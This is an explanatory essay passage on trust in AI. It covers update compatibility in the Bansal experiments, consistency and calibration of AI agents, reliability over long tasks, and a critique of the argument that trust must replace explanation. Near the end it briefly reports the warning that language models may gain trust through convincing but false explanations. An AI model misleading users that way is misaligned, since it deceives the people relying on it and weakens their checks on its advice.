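An update can make a user's experience of a system misleading. This is how more accurate versions made people's results worse in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the analyst sees equal numbers of daytime and night-time images, and the old classifier correctly labelled 95 per cent of the daytime images and 60 per cent of the night-time ones. The analyst, who is right 80 per cent of the time, has learned to follow the classifier by day and ignore it at night. An update changes its accuracy to 91 per cent by day and 88 per cent at night.

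| | Classifier alone | Analyst and classifier together |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| After it, with the analyst's old habits | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| After it, if the analyst follows every flag | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The classifier has improved by 12 points, but it and the analyst together do 2 points worse until the analyst's habits change. The classifier now makes more errors by day, when the analyst sees no reason to check, and the analyst rejects its good advice at night.

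Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on the three prediction tasks they tried, so they added a penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old version had handled correctly. Developers can set the size of this penalty to choose how much accuracy, if any, to give up for compatibility.

Users can't choose how developers retrain a commercial system, but they can check whether its behaviour has changed. The analyst could keep 50 varied images that the old classifier got right and run them again after each update. If the new version fails on 5 per cent of such images, the check has about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. Any failures would show the analyst where to look, but not how common the problem is.

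### Consistency and predictability in AI agents

The record of an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, is harder to summarise with a single success rate. Two agents can both succeed in 80 per cent of attempts even if the first always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while the second has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, every time.

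Two agents can both average 80 per cent on a set of tasks when one always succeeds on the same 80 per cent of them and the other has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding on any attempt at any task. Testers can tell them apart by repeating each task and counting it as passed only if every attempt succeeds. With five independent attempts, the first agent still scores 80 per cent, but the second scores 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check every result from the second because it can fail on any task.

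A consistent agent can still be wrong, since it may make the same mistake every time. Users also need predictability, which means being able to tell in advance whether an attempt will succeed. Testers can measure this by recording the agent's estimate of its chances before each task, then calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) and how well the estimates separate successes from failures. An operator who must delegate a whole mission in advance would benefit more from a good estimate at the start than from a confidence score at the end.

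An agent's reliability also depends on the length of the task. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success and the agent can't correct its mistakes, it will complete only about 37 per cent of tasks that take 100 steps. An agent's record on short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on long ones.

### Does trust have to replace explanation?

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* presents a mathematical argument that explanation can fail even if everyone is honest, rational and motivated. It treats explanation as a search. The explainer knows N concepts, the listener shares K of them, and the explainer must find a shared one from which to build towards the new idea. Neither side knows in advance which concepts they share. In the simplest version, the average number of attempts is

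N ÷ (K + 1)

The explainer needs an average of 30 attempts when 9 of 300 concepts are shared, and 3 when 99 are shared. An expert system that knows more than its user can therefore be harder to learn from if the number of concepts they share stays the same.

Each attempt at an explanation takes time, and each failure is evidence that the system and the user share little. If they begin with no idea how much they share, the first attempt has an even chance of success, but after one failure the next has only about a one in three chance. At some point it makes sense to stop, even though a good explanation exists. The user must then reject the system's advice or accept it on trust.

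The argument is persuasive about busy users, since a doctor with ten minutes for each patient can't keep asking until an explanation makes sense. But it shows only that explanation can fail, not that it usually will. It also depends on how much time and effort each attempt takes, and a chatbot can produce many explanations quickly, though someone still has to read them.

Needing to trust a system doesn't make that trust warranted, as *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* acknowledges. The paper warns that language models may gain trust through convincing but false explanations, after which people ask for fewer explanations. It recommends independent checks and a record of reliability in each field, like the one that leads people to trust calculators. This might favour specialised systems over general-purpose ones, because a classifier that only looks for loading can build a useful record within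 months, while a chatbot may face questions that nobody has tested.

The main weakness of the argument is the assumption that explanation is all or nothing. The analyst may never understand why the classifier flagged an image, but can still learn that it classified 60 per cent of night-time images correctly in last month's test and that parked trucks often cause errors. These facts help the analyst decide whether to follow the flag, even though they don't explain it.
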